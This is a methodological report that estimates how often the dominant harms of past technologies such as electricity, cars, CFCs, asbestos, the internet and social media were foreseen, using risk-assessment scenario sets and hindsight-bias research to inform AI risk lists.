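# Were the major harms of past general-purpose technologies foreseen when they were introduced?

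## The question and its terms

In 1889 New Yorkers feared the electric wires over their streets, and *Fearing electricity* (Sullivan, 1995) traces the height of that fear to a series of accidents that year. By 1930 the makers of a new refrigerant had checked its boiling point, flammability and toxicity, according to the magazine *Invention & Technology*, but they had not considered the ozone layer.

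The refrigerant was the first of the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon. Its makers sensibly tested it for flammability and toxicity, since the refrigerants then in use could burn or poison people. Those tests could not have detected the harm that later made CFCs notorious.

The question is what share of the harms that turned out to matter most for a major technology was missing from the worries of the people who first lived with it. The cases are electricity, fossil fuels, the automobile, CFCs, the internet and social media. The answer bears on artificial intelligence (AI) because anyone now listing its dangers would like to know how much such lists have tended to leave out.

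### Why a risk assessor asks

The usual format of a risk assessment goes back to two American engineering consultants. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced the subject to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and how bad the result would be. An analyst answers by writing out scenarios, one to a row. Row *i* holds a scenario s_i, its probability p_i and its damage x_i, and the risk is the whole table:

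R = {(s_i, p_i, x_i)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

The format has lasted. Paté-Cornell (2025) still describes quantitative risk analysis as computing the probabilities and consequences of failure scenarios.

Many analysts then multiply each probability by its damage and add up the rows. Kaplan and Garrick disliked that step because it treats a rare catastrophe and a frequent nuisance as the same thing, and they preferred to keep the full curve of probability against damage. The choice makes no difference for the present question, because both methods leave out any scenario that nobody wrote down, however carefully analysts work on the existing rows.

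Critics had already made this point about the Reactor Safety Study, the 1975 US government assessment of accidents at nuclear power plants. They argued that no finite list can cover the endless possible scenarios, so the danger lies in what the analysts have not thought of. Kaplan and Garrick agreed that any list is incomplete but rejected the conclusion that nobody should build reactors. They reasoned that any alternative to a reactor also has an incomplete list of risks, so incompleteness by itself cannot decide between them. That seems right, but it leaves open whether the lists omit the same amount of risk for every option.

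They proposed adding one more row, number N+1, for "other", which covers everything not on the list. An analyst then has to give that row a probability and ask what evidence there is for it. One piece of evidence is always available, which is that nothing in the "other" row has happened yet, or it would have a row of its own. The analyst can use Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, to calculate how much difference this should make. If unlisted scenarios occur at a steady rate of φ a year, the chance of T years without one is e^(−φT). Suppose an analyst initially considers two rates equally likely, one such event every 20 years and one every 200. The chance of forty years without an event is 82% under the lower rate and 14% under the higher, so the analyst's belief in the higher rate should fall from 50% to about 14%.

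The calculation works for a harm that is obvious when it happens, such as a burst pipe, but not for one that builds up unseen, because then "nothing has happened" means only that nobody has noticed anything. Someone who applied it to CFCs in 1970 would have been reassured by forty years without any noticed harm, even though the gases were accumulating in the air throughout that time.

The "other" row therefore needs further evidence, and engineers have some. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) compares the risk that analysts would have calculated from the scenarios they knew with the risk that later accidents revealed. For the US Space Shuttle just before its 25th flight, on which the Challenger broke up, the revealed risk was about five times the calculated risk, so a careful analyst would have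 missed about four fifths of it. The Reactor Safety Study had predicted one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, but commercial nuclear reactors had suffered three in about 15,000 reactor-years, or one per 5,000.

The gap varied between systems, from about tenfold for the early Soviet Molniya and Soyuz launchers, which their builders developed in a great hurry, to almost nothing for the American Delta rocket. Benjamin and colleagues explain that Delta's engineers started from an older rocket and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. This matters for Kaplan and Garrick's reply to their critics, because although every option has an incomplete list, a novel option's list may well be much less complete.

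These factors are rough. The Shuttle's "true" risk comes from applying a late model to the early flights, and three core melts are too few to estimate a rate well. The category also mixes scenarios that nobody had listed with scenarios that somebody had listed but rated too low. A more basic limit is that each factor covers one kind of event that everyone had agreed to count, such as a lost crew or a melted core. When a technology spreads through a whole society, much of the difficulty is knowing which kinds of harm to count. The history of earlier technologies is the closest experience we have of that problem.

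### Terms

A general-purpose technology is one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions; electricity is the standard example. The definition comes from *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg 1992), which the *Journal of Econometrics* published in 1995. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) includes steam engines, electricity, semiconductors and the internet among its historical examples. Those examples don't include automobiles or social media, and they include fossil fuels only indirectly, through the steam engine, so some of this report's cases fit the label better than others.

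CFCs do not fit the definition. According to Salem Press, they served as refrigerants, solvents, aerosol propellants and blowing agents for plastic foam, which is far fewer uses than electricity has. They arguably meet the third part of the definition, since safe refrigeration made other products possible, but they never spread to most sectors. They still belong among the cases because their record is unusually clear. It includes a definite year of introduction, tests that show what the makers were worried about, and a date for the discovery of the later harm. Including them does introduce a bias. People remember CFCs because of the ozone layer, so the case was almost certain to count as a failure of foresight before anyone scored it. An estimate of how often harms were foreseen deserves suspicion if it depends heavily on this case.

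Four more terms recur.

- A risk list is the set of harms that people of a given time put on record as possible results of a technology. One entry on electricity's list is the New York mayor's statement, in the New York Sun's *Mayor Grant Right* of October 1889, that no insulation could make electric wire safe.
- A dominant harm is one that later ranks among a technology's largest by deaths, illness, cost or breadth of social effect. Ozone loss is a dominant harm of CFCs.
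- A scenario set is the list of ways things could go wrong from which a risk assessment starts. In a reactor study, "pipe break" is one item in the set.
- Completeness uncertainty is the uncertainty about a risk estimate that comes from scenarios left out of it. A power plant whose analysts have never modelled earthquakes has some.

The last term comes from nuclear regulation. In *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) divide it into known and unknown omissions ("PRA" is probabilistic risk assessment, the kind of analysis described above). An omission is known when analysts left out a hazard because they had no method for it, had no budget, or thought it negligible. It is unknown when nobody has recognised that the failure could occur. Analysts can handle a known omission with a bounding analysis,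 in which they assume something pessimistic about the missing item and check whether the total risk still stays within limits. They can't do this for an unknown omission because they haven't identified what is missing, so Drouin and colleagues rely on other protections, such as safety margins.

Some people in the field do not think unknown omissions are the main problem. Garrick (2018), in *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences*, looked back on more than sixty years of practice and called incompleteness the criticism of quantitative risk analysis that stands out above all others. But he argued that much of it is a choice, because analysts know how to make fuller assessments and do not make them when regulations do not require it. If the gaps in AI scenario sets are mostly of this kind, more work would fill them, but it will help less if history is full of harms that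 nobody at the time could have listed.

### Foreseen, foreseeable, acted on

Arguments about technological surprise often conflate three questions: whether anyone foresaw a harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it with the science of the day, and whether anyone acted on the warning. The answers can differ for the same harm.

The phrase "unintended consequences" causes some of the confusion, because people can expect a consequence they don't intend. In *Better anticipating unintended consequences*, Andrews gives the example of a doctor who prescribes a painkiller that causes drowsiness and tells the patient not to drive. The doctor expects the drowsiness but doesn't intend it. We can therefore learn little about foresight from a list of unintended consequences without checking what people expected in each case.

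The written record can in principle show whether anyone foresaw a harm, but whether anyone could have foreseen it is a judgement about a past that did not happen, and the answer depends on the date one picks. Andrews dates the CFC patents from 1930, the confirmation that the ozone layer exists to 1931, and the confirmation that it shields life from ultraviolet light to 1934, so it is hard to see how the inventors could have foreseen the damage. Production at industrial scale picked up only in the late 1930s, when a chemist could have known that the ozone layer protected life. Scientists did not link CFCs to ozone loss until 1974. Andrews describes that discovery as a projection from known chemistry, which suggests that someone might have made it sooner, but how much sooner depends on how much curiosity one assumes in people who had no particular reason to look.

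Foreseeing a harm is different from acting to prevent it. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) collects cases, including lead in petrol and second-hand tobacco smoke, in which early warnings existed and no preventive action followed. The agency calls these cases false negatives and concludes that the evidence justified acting much earlier. Once someone had warned of the harm, people were failing to act on a harm already foreseen. A historian who counted every such case as an unforeseen harm would greatly overstate the miss rate (the share of dominant harms that people failed to foresee). But a warning that arrived forty years after a technology went on sale does not show that anyone foresaw the harm at the start. For example, nobody warned of ozone loss from CFCs in 1930, scientists did in 1974, and governments agreed a treaty in 1987.

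The European Environment Agency also reports that false positives, cases where governments regulated against a danger that turned out not to warrant it, are comparatively few. This finding covers only fears that led to regulation. Newspapers can report a fear for years without any rule following, so the finding does not show how many fears proved unfounded. The agency also chose its topics on expert advice rather than by sampling, so its cases cannot be used to estimate a rate of any kind.

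Each question points to a different remedy. If warnings were ignored, the remedy is better institutions, since a longer list of scenarios would not help. Harms that people could have foreseen but did not call for a wider search involving more kinds of experts. Where the science did not yet exist, people can only leave a margin for error and watch early for trouble. The estimate is based on what people did foresee, because someone with a list of AI scenarios today is in the same position as the refrigerant makers of 1930, who could use only the list they had and not what a cleverer group might have added.

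### The steps of the estimate

1. Set the rules. Decide what counts as foreseeing a harm, and by what date, before opening any of the cases.
2. Choose the technologies, and the harms to score for each. Picking famous disasters would push the rate up.
3. Score each harm against documents from its own time, since later recollections tend to discover prophets.
4. Compute the miss rate, with a range wide enough for a handful of cases.
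5. Study the misses for what they have in common. If one type of harm accounts for most of them, the type may be more useful than the rate.
6. Check the result against AI, by comparing early predictions about language models (systems that produce text) with the harms that people have since observed.
7. Judge whether a rate from older technologies transfers to AI at all, and in which direction it is likely to be off.
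8. Apply what survives to the "other" row of an AI scenario set.

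## What counts as a harm having been foreseen

How often people foresaw a harm depends heavily on the standard used for foresight. In the 1850s a French lawyer, Eugène Huzar, predicted that within a century or two the world's railways, steamboats and factories would emit billions of tons of carbon dioxide and might "trouble a little the world's harmony". *Beck Back in the 19th Century* (Fressoz 2007), a history of early arguments about technological danger, describes his other predictions. Huzar also worried that coal mining would tilt the Earth's axis and that canals between oceans would disturb the currents and cause terrible floods. The scenario he favoured for the end of the world was a future substance that could set fire to water. Anyone who credits Huzar with foreseeing climate change has to decide how to weigh these other predictions.

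### The three tests

The scores rest on three tests, which are a device made for this estimate rather than an established method.

A harm counts as named if somebody stated publicly and in writing that the technology might cause it. Anyone can have made the statement, including a campaigner or a person writing to a newspaper. The statement has to identify the kind of injury and who or what suffers it. For example, "This dust damages the lungs of the people who work in it" would count, but "no good will come of this" would be too vague.

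A harm counts as explained if somebody also gave a broadly correct cause and a reason that other people could check, such as an observation, an experiment or an argument from accepted science. The author needs relevant knowledge but no particular title, so a factory inspector can qualify.

A harm counts as ranked if people whose job was to prioritize dangers treated it as one of the technology's main ones. The evidence can be a law, an inquiry that led to action, an insurer's refusal of cover or a chapter in a standard textbook. It must come from at least two independent bodies, not counting whoever raised the alarm. A harm mentioned only once does not count, even if so few harms were recorded that it technically tops the list.

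Each test applies both at the technology's introduction, when it first went on sale, and at its mass adoption, when it had reached a large share of households or firms. Only documents published by the date being tested count, so a harm can pass a test at mass adoption that it failed at introduction.

### Why no single test is enough

Naming a harm is too easy a test when many people are making predictions. Suppose that each of n writers independently has a small chance q of mentioning a given harm by luck. The chance that at least one of them mentions it is 1 − (1 − q)^n, which is 95% when q is 1% and n is 300. Real writers copy one another, so the effective n is smaller than the number of writers, but a popular technology attracts a lot of commentary. If few harms went unnamed, that might therefore show only that people wrote a great deal.

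The explanation test has the opposite fault, because people can know a danger well without understanding what causes it. Fressoz describes how French officials between the 1820s and the 1860s kept a register of steam boilers, inspected them every year and investigated every explosion. Throughout that period, engineers could not explain many of the explosions. One theory was that the water hovered on a bubble of overheated steam, then dropped onto the hot metal and suddenly turned to steam. A scorer who used only the explanation test would record boiler explosions as unforeseen, even though government engineers were inspecting boilers to prevent them.

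A ranking would not distinguish ignorance from inaction, because a society that ignored a correct warning would get the same score as one that heard no warning.

The three results are more useful together than separately. If a harm fails all three tests, nobody was thinking about it, as far as the record shows. If it passes on naming and explanation but fails on ranking, somebody had worked it out but the people in charge gave it little weight. In a present-day set of scenarios, the first case corresponds to a missing scenario, and the second to a scenario whose probability or damage is estimated too low.

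### Rules for hard cases

- Vague prophecy fails. Huzar's remark about carbon dioxide is specific about the source and the gas but says almost nothing about the injury. A strict scorer would fail it on naming and a generous one would pass it. No reader should pass it on explanation, since "trouble the world's harmony" gives no mechanism.
- Fiction can pass on naming if it ties a recognisable harm to the actual technology. It can't pass the other two tests by itself. Ibsen's *An Enemy of the People* (1882), in which a doctor discovers a health hazard that threatens his town's economy, would fail even on naming because a reader could not have used it as a warning about any particular technology.
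- A right harm with a wrong cause passes on naming and fails on explanation. It may still pass on ranking, as boiler explosions did.
- A right effect that its predictor welcomed fails on naming, as with early scientists who expected carbon dioxide to warm the climate and thought this an improvement. The scorer should note the prediction separately, because the science was available, but a risk assessor who took those scientists' view would have had no reason to write down a harm.
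- A warning known only inside a company counts from the day it becomes public. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* distinguishes ignorance across a whole society from "institutional ignorance", where the information exists somewhere but the people deciding do not have it. An outside assessor faced with a secret file is in that second position. The scorer should still mark such cases, since disclosure would fix them and a better imagination would not.
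- A warning about one injury covers a later one only if the precautions it called for would have prevented most of the later injury. Without this rule a scorer could stretch "bad for the lungs" to cover every disease of the chest.

### Hindsight

Anyone applying these rules already knows how each technology turned out. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper) reports three experiments on how knowing the outcome affects judgement. Students in Israel read a short passage about an unfamiliar event, such as Britain's war of 1814 against the Gurkhas of Nepal, and gave a probability to each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage, while four other groups also read a sentence presenting one of the outcomes as what had happened. Each of these four groups was given a different outcome, so three of them were given a false one.

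In all 24 comparisons, students who had read that an outcome occurred gave it a higher probability than students who had not, by 10.8 percentage points on average. In one group, students who had read that the British won put the probability of a British victory at 57%, compared with 34% among those who had not. Reading an outcome also changed which facts students considered important. Those who thought the British had won gave more weight than those who thought the Gurkhas had won to the statement that British officers learned caution after some sharp defeats.

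Some of that shift may be reasonable, because an outcome is evidence about the situation that produced it. The other two experiments are more worrying for a historian. Fischhoff told 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as if they did not know it, but their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average. He then asked 94 students to guess how other students who had not known the outcome had answered, and they guessed 8.7 points too high. Scoring old documents resembles this last task because it requires reconstructing what other people thought before the event.

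The less likely students had thought an outcome was, the more they raised their estimate of its odds after reading that it had happened. If this holds generally, someone scoring past harms today will most overrate the predictability of those that people least expected. Part of the pattern could be an artefact, though, because a random error that makes the original estimate too low also makes the later rise look larger.

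Attempts to replicate the experiments have since had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one success, a 2021 repeat of the second experiment with 890 participants, and two failures. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants who first judged an outcome in hindsight lowered their estimate from 59% to 49% when asked for a foresight judgement, so people can apparently sometimes discount what they know. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants rated outcomes as less foreseeable afterwards, but remembered their own forecasts as closer to what happened than they had been. The size of the bias in a careful scorer is therefore uncertain, and people's memories of what they expected seem to be particularly poor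 evidence of what they foresaw.

Three precautions take little effort, so they are worth taking anyway. The scorer works from documents dated before the cut-off and gives no credit for memoirs. Two people score each harm separately and publish their disagreements. Ideally, one of them lists every danger in a document before learning which harms are being tested. Only one person scored the harms in the following sections, so arguable scores are best read as ranges.

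The remaining precaution is to record false alarms, meaning feared harms that did not occur or proved minor. Huzar's prediction about carbon dioxide is then recorded together with those about the tilted axis and the burning oceans. Without that record, a forecaster who predicted every possible harm would appear to have exceptional foresight. A later section, which converts the scores into a rate, discusses a study of alleged false alarms.

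### Asbestos as a worked example

Asbestos, a fireproof mineral fibre, is not among the scored technologies, so it can serve for practice without affecting the rate. It is one of the case studies in the first volume of *Late lessons from early warnings*, which the European Environment Agency published in 2001. The agency asked the author of each case four questions:

1. When was the first credible scientific early warning?
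2. What did regulators and other responsible bodies do, or fail to do, about the risk?
3. What were the costs and benefits of that?
4. What lessons follow for future decisions?

The authors found the question about costs and benefits the hardest. From their answers to the first two questions, the agency concluded that the gap between identifying a problem and acting on it effectively often lasted decades, and sometimes more than a century.

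This method measures delay well but foresight less well, because every case is a hazard that turned out to be real, and the author judges which early warning was "credible" knowing it was correct. The questions also don't cover how widely people were already using the technology when the warning came.

Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, date the start of modern asbestos mining to 1879, in Canada. They report no warning from that time, so by every test its harm was not foreseen at its introduction. The earliest warning they found came in 1898 from Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors. The government's medical inspector had examined the dust under a microscope and seen sharp, jagged particles like glass. Deane wrote that the effects were injurious where these particles hung in the air of a workroom, "as might have been expected". That year's report on dusty trades also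 mentioned confirmed cases of lung damage in workers.

That meets the criteria of naming the harm and explaining it. Deane's phrase also suggests that she was reasoning from what people knew about other dusts. If so, somebody could have made the same inference in 1879.

Ranking is much harder to establish. Bartrip (1998), in *Too little, too late*, points out that inspectors singled out asbestos as one of four dusty trades in 1898, but that it got fewer than six lines in a 536-page report the following year. Thomas Oliver's *Dangerous Trades* (1902) mentions it once in 891 pages. Oliver later devoted more than 100 pages of another book to dusty occupations and left out asbestos. As late as 1929, a chest specialist said he could find nothing about it in the standard works on lung disease.

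However, Gee and Greenberg report that by 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada, one group with a strong interest in getting the ranking right, were refusing to cover asbestos workers. British inspectors had pressed for better ventilation by then, but their inquiries of 1912 and 1917 found too little evidence for further action. A generous scorer could pass asbestos on ranking in 1918. It clearly passes by 1931, when Britain introduced dust controls after a government study found lung scarring in 66% of those who had worked with asbestos for 20 years or more.

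Bartrip's larger complaint is that historians have collected scattered remarks from long reports and made them look like an alarm that the government ignored. Gee and Greenberg say the inspectors' observations were indeed ignored. Much of the dispute goes away once we separate the tests, because Gee and Greenberg have a good case that people named and explained the disease early, and Bartrip has a good case that few ranked it. Bartrip also argues that there was no compelling medical evidence before the late 1920s. That seems fair, but the evidence was missing partly because nobody looked for it. In 1906 a London doctor told a government inquiry about a patient who said he was the only survivor of ten people in his workroom, and nobody checked the claim.

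The 1898 report also shows why scorers should go back to the original documents. In Bartrip's transcription, asbestos was among the trades that "specially came under observation". *Hazards of unsettling the dust*, a 2001 book review in Times Higher Education, calls it one of the "four most serious occupational dusts of the year". Even Gee and Greenberg's quotation of Deane's sentence is worded differently from Bartrip's.

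The example so far concerns asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, but most of the deaths that Gee and Greenberg project for the European Union come from mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. They cite an estimate of 250,000 cases over 35 years. The dates look very different when each disease has its own row.

| Harm | Named | Explained | Ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestosis | 1898 | 1898 | 1931, or 1918 on a generous reading |
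| Lung cancer | 1930s | 1938, when German authorities accepted the cause | 1970s in Britain |
| Mesothelioma | 1940s–1950s | 1960 | 1970s in Britain |

Under the rule about precautions, Deane's 1898 warning about asbestos does not cover mesothelioma, which counts as a separate harm. She called for less dust in the factories. Mesothelioma could follow from only months of exposure, and its victims included children who had played on waste dumps and a surgeon who had walked through hospital tunnels with damaged pipe insulation. Factory ventilation would not have saved them. In its preface, the European Environment Agency describes the 1898 warning as the first clear and credible one about asbestos, and also says that mesothelioma took society by surprise. Both statements are true, and scoring asbestos as a single harm would have hidden one of them.

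According to Gee and Greenberg, by about 1949 the asbestos industry held two unpublished American reports of excess cancers in mice that had breathed the dust. Under the company rule, those reports would not count as foresight by society until somebody published them.

### Were earlier societies aware of the risks?

Fressoz wrote about Huzar to argue with the sociologist Ulrich Beck. As Fressoz summarises him, Beck held that the dangers of industrial society used to be local, limited in time and insurable. In Beck's view, people have faced risks that are global, hard to calculate and produced by technology itself only in the last couple of generations, and our ancestors largely believed in progress and dealt with accidents after they happened.

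Fressoz replies that nineteenth-century France argued about such risks constantly. When smallpox vaccination arrived in 1800, opponents said that two years was too short to reveal its long-term effects and wanted doctors to observe the first patients for years before continuing. In the 1820s Parisians objected to a gas tank ten times larger than the biggest in London. Scientists, some of whom had invested in the technology, conceded that an explosion would be a disaster for the neighbourhood but called it practically impossible. The government allowed the project under strict technical conditions.

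If Beck is right, the harms of electricity, coal and the early automobile should fail the naming test more often than those of the internet and social media. If Fressoz is right, both groups should pass it about equally often, and more of the failures should come on the ranking test, where the authorities knew of the fear and went ahead anyway.

The scores are only weak evidence for an answer. Fressoz chose technologies that caused controversy, so his cases do not show how many arrived without any, and several of the fears he describes were false alarms. More writing also survives from recent decades, and it is easier to search, which would make recent societies look more far-sighted even if they weren't. A high pass rate for the older technologies would therefore support Fressoz more strongly than a high pass rate for the newer ones would support Beck.

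Fressoz's history also points to a bias in the sample. He stresses that opposition sometimes made a technology safer. In the 1820s, landowners near Marseille won such large damages from chemical works that it became worthwhile to trap the acid fumes, and one manufacturer dug long tunnels in the chalk hills to do it. When a warning keeps a harm small in this way, the harm is not among the dominant harms that the estimate scores. The miss rate will therefore tend to overstate how often people failed to foresee harms.

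## Choosing the technologies, the dates and the harms to score

The choice of cases can also raise the miss rate, and not only because of CFCs. People who write about failures of foresight focus on large, surprising harms, so a sample of technologies drawn from their work will include many surprises.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that people failed to foresee 30% of all dominant harms, and that an unforeseen harm is three times as likely as a foreseen one to become a standard example. The miss rate among the standard examples would then be (0.3 × 3) / (0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1), or 56%. Nobody knows the real multiplier, so a scorer can't simply correct for it afterwards. It is safer to choose the technologies by a rule that ignores how their harms turned out.

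### A list made for another purpose

*Economic Transformations*, by the economists Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar (2005), has a suitable list of 24 general-purpose technologies, from the domestication of plants to nanotechnology, compiled to explain long-term economic growth. In *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey later set out six characteristics of such a technology, none of which is causing harm. The six go beyond the usual three-part definition by requiring, for example, that the technology has no close substitute and that it leads to some inventions that transform economic, social or political life.

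Bekar and colleagues deliberately leave a technology's effect on the whole economy out of their definition of a general-purpose technology. If the definition required large effects, nobody could use the list to test whether general-purpose technologies always have them. They argue that lasers have all six defining characteristics but fitted into the existing economy without much disruption. A fair sample for studying foresight must likewise allow for technologies whose harms were small or expected.

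The list is somewhat biased, because technologies that transform society have more opportunities to damage it, and those that people abandoned out of fear never spread far enough to qualify.

Economists also disagree about what belongs on the list. Some recognise only two or three general-purpose technologies since the industrial revolution. Mokyr (2006), in a review of *Economic Transformations*, asked why ships qualify and the screw does not, and whether "factory production" is a technique at all. These objections matter less here than in growth theory, because a technology's omission from the list has no obvious connection with whether its harms were foreseen.

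Ten of the 24 technologies, from farming to the printing press, predate the industrial revolution, and anything like a list of risks from the time probably survives for few of them. Biotechnology and nanotechnology are probably too new for anyone to know their dominant harms. A thorough study would score all the remaining technologies or a random sample of them.

The six cases scored here are a compromise. Electricity, the automobile and the internet are on the list, and fossil fuels are covered by the steam engine and the internal combustion engine, but CFCs and social media are not on it. The cases also leave out railways and aeroplanes, which are on the list, even though the risk of an aeroplane crash was easy to foresee. The sample therefore probably still leans towards surprises. A partial check is to calculate the miss rate both for all thirteen harms and for the nine that belong to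 technologies on the list.

### Introduction or mass adoption

Bekar and colleagues warn that a general-purpose technology rarely has a single starting date. The computer clearly was not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was by 1990, but people can argue about any year in between. For electricity, they note that their earlier book put great weight on the practical dynamo of 1867, while two other economists began the electrical era in 1894. New York's alarm about overhead wires in 1889 would therefore count as a warning before introduction if the date is 1894, but as one 22 years after it if the date is 1867. Dating introduction from the first sale leaves less room for choosing a date, but still leaves some.

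Dating mass adoption also requires a threshold, which here is half the households in a leading country, or half the firms where firms are the main users. The telephone is not among the scored technologies, but it shows how much the date could vary without a threshold. According to Elon University, Americans had almost 49,000 telephones around 1880. Bell's system had nearly 600,000 by 1900 and 5.8 million by 1910, and the country connected its 30 millionth in 1948. A scorer who chose 1948 over 1910 would count warnings made over nearly forty more years.

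Scores at the two dates measure different things. A score at introduction shows whether anybody recognised the harm while it was still easy to change course. This can be a harsh test, because the technology may later become something else. Bekar and colleagues say that inventors built computers and the internet for specific uses, and that it came as a surprise when these became general-purpose technologies.

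Scoring at mass adoption gives people time to notice what the technology has become. The miss rate can't be higher then than at introduction, because a harm that passes a test at introduction still passes it at mass adoption. But some of the improvement comes from people observing harms rather than foreseeing them. By the time half the households in a country own cars, a newspaper that reports road deaths is describing a harm that is already happening.

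The harm can also change between the two dates. Early telephone users worried about privacy because operators, and neighbours on shared lines, could listen to their calls. Later users had to put up with telemarketers. A private line stops neighbours from listening but doesn't stop telemarketers from calling, so under the rule about precautions, the early worry does not cover telemarketing.

Fossil fuels fit this scheme badly because people burned coal for centuries before anyone built a steam engine, so any year of introduction has to be set by convention. The best a scorer can do is publish the year in which the harm first passed each test, as in the asbestos table, so that readers can apply a different cut-off.

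### What people expected of the telephone

In the 1970s researchers developed a way of recovering what people had once expected of an old technology. The method came out of technology assessment, the attempt to study a technology's wider effects as well as its value to whoever makes or buys it. Scientific American's *The Assessment of Technology* explains that this is needed because companies, individuals and public agencies weigh the gains and losses to themselves, and so are likely to overlook important implications. Polluted air and deteriorating cities are among the results. In June 1976 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, held four days of hearings on the state of this work in government and industry.

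Retrospective technology assessment applies the same approach to a technology whose effects people can already observe. The best-known example is *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983) by Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Pool and his colleagues collected forecasts made between 1876, when Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone, and the Second World War. The collection included an 1878 letter from Bell advising the organisers of a new telephone company, and writings by journalists, historians and sociologists. They asked which forecasts had been good, which had gone wrong, and why.

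Elon University's summary of the book lists about seventeen predicted effects of the telephone. People expected it to help democracy, let workers leave the cities, reduce loneliness and encourage world peace. Only about three effects are plainly unwelcome: more crime, less business for the postal service and a decline in the art of writing. Privacy was a separate worry. This proportion is only a rough guide, because the summary's author stresses how closely the telephone forecasts resemble later ones about the internet and may have favoured forecasts that fit the comparison.

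Some forecasts conflicted. People expected the telephone to help both criminals and the police, and some thought it would defeat crime altogether. Looking back from 1976, Pool's group was skeptical of that last idea and noted that it came from journalists and reformers, not from the telephone's developers or experts in law enforcement. With predictions on both sides, somebody was likely to be right, so scoring a harm as foreseen just because someone named it would mean little here.

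Pool's group found it disturbing that historians, social scientists and journalists had produced so few significant forecasts or analyses of the telephone's social effects. The lack of analyses makes scoring difficult, because a scorer has to know what a technology did before checking who predicted it. Deaths from electric shock leave a fairly clear record, but a gradual change in how people live may still be hard to identify a century later.

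Forecasters seem to do better with inventions than with their consequences. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) examined forecasts made in 1967 of future inventions. About 80% of those in computing and communication were correct, compared with less than about half in other fields. According to *What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological Future?* (The Frailest Thing, 2018), the historian Jill Lepore reviewed a set of forecasts made in 1968 and concluded that most of the predicted machines had arrived, but that most had consequences "wildly different from those anticipated". One of the forecasters, J. R. Pierce of Bell Labs, rightly expected people to send pictures and text and to operate computers from a distance, but admitted that he could not guess what this would do to the world. Lepore's conclusion is an impression rather than a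 count, and neither set of forecasts dealt specifically with harms. Together, though, they suggest that a good record of predicting inventions is little evidence that the same people would have foreseen the damage.

Some quotations about the telephone are also too doubtful to score. Elon University reproduces a scornful report on Bell's invention by a committee of the telegraph company Western Union, but notes that some people believe it is apocryphal. The same page dates President Rutherford Hayes's dismissal of the telephone to 1876, but he did not take office until 1877. Researchers can avoid some of these problems by collecting predictions while a technology is still young. Pew Research Center (2005) describes one such collection, of predictions about the internet from 1990 to 1995.

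### Which harms are dominant

Which of a technology's harms is largest depends on what one measures. For electricity, a count of deaths would compare shocks and fires with illness caused by pollution from power stations. A count of people affected would favour dependence on the supply, because a blackout affects almost everyone even if few people die. Dependence is almost part of the definition of a general-purpose technology. To show how widely people use electricity, Bekar and colleagues point to everything that stops working when a city loses power.

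Measuring breadth also brings in effects that not everybody regards as harms. Bekar and colleagues describe how the mass-produced family car helped to create the suburb and changed where people live, first in North America and then elsewhere. They present this as an example of transformation, without calling it good or bad, and somebody who likes suburbs might not consider car-dependent land use a harm. Counting only deaths would avoid this disagreement but would exclude the loss of privacy. Here, a harm qualifies if it ranks near the top on any one measure, which includes more of the slow and scattered harms than a count of deaths would.

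The ranking also changes with time. Known damage tends to grow after the first discovery, a pattern the European Environment Agency calls "harm expansion". The agency reports that researchers linked smoking to lung cancer in 1951 and later to other cancers, heart disease and damage to the foetus. In the 1960s, the known victims of PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, were eagles that failed to reproduce. Scientists now also link PCBs to cancer and to neurological problems in children. A ranking of PCB harms made in 1970 would presumably have put the harm to eagles first.

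The list of a technology's known harms grows over time, which makes the newest technologies look better than they should. If social media is doing serious damage that nobody has noticed yet, it counts as a harm that people failed to foresee, but it can't appear in any table drawn up today. Pool's 1983 retrospective assessment of the telephone had a similar problem, even though the telephone was a much older technology. According to a post on ibiblio, an online library, mobile phones have left the telephone a work in progress, which casts some doubt on calling the 1983 assessment retrospective.

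### The thirteen harms

The table lists the harms to be scored. The last column is a judgement about which measure makes each harm large, and is not based on a common tally of deaths or costs.

| Technology | Harm | What it covers | Large by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Shock and fire | Injuries from current and from fires that it starts | Deaths |
| Electricity | Power-station pollution | Illness from smoke and other emissions, leaving out carbon dioxide | Deaths, illness |
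| Electricity | Dependence on supply | Disruption when the power fails | Breadth, cost |
| Fossil fuels | Warming | Climate change from carbon dioxide, whatever people burn the fuel for | Breadth, cost |
| Automobile | Crashes | Deaths and injuries on the road | Deaths |
| Automobile | Exhaust, including lead | Illness from exhaust gases and from lead added to petrol | Illness |
| Automobile | Car-dependent land use | Places where people can't manage without a car | Breadth |
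| CFCs | Ozone loss | More ultraviolet light reaching the ground | Illness, breadth |
| CFCs | Greenhouse effect | Warming from the CFCs themselves | Breadth |
| Internet | Computer crime | Theft, fraud and sabotage over networks | Cost |
| Internet | Loss of privacy | Collection and exposure of personal information | Breadth |
| Social media | Harm to adolescents' mental health | Illness and distress that use of the services causes | Illness |
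| Social media | Incitement and disinformation | Violence and false beliefs that spread through the services | Breadth |

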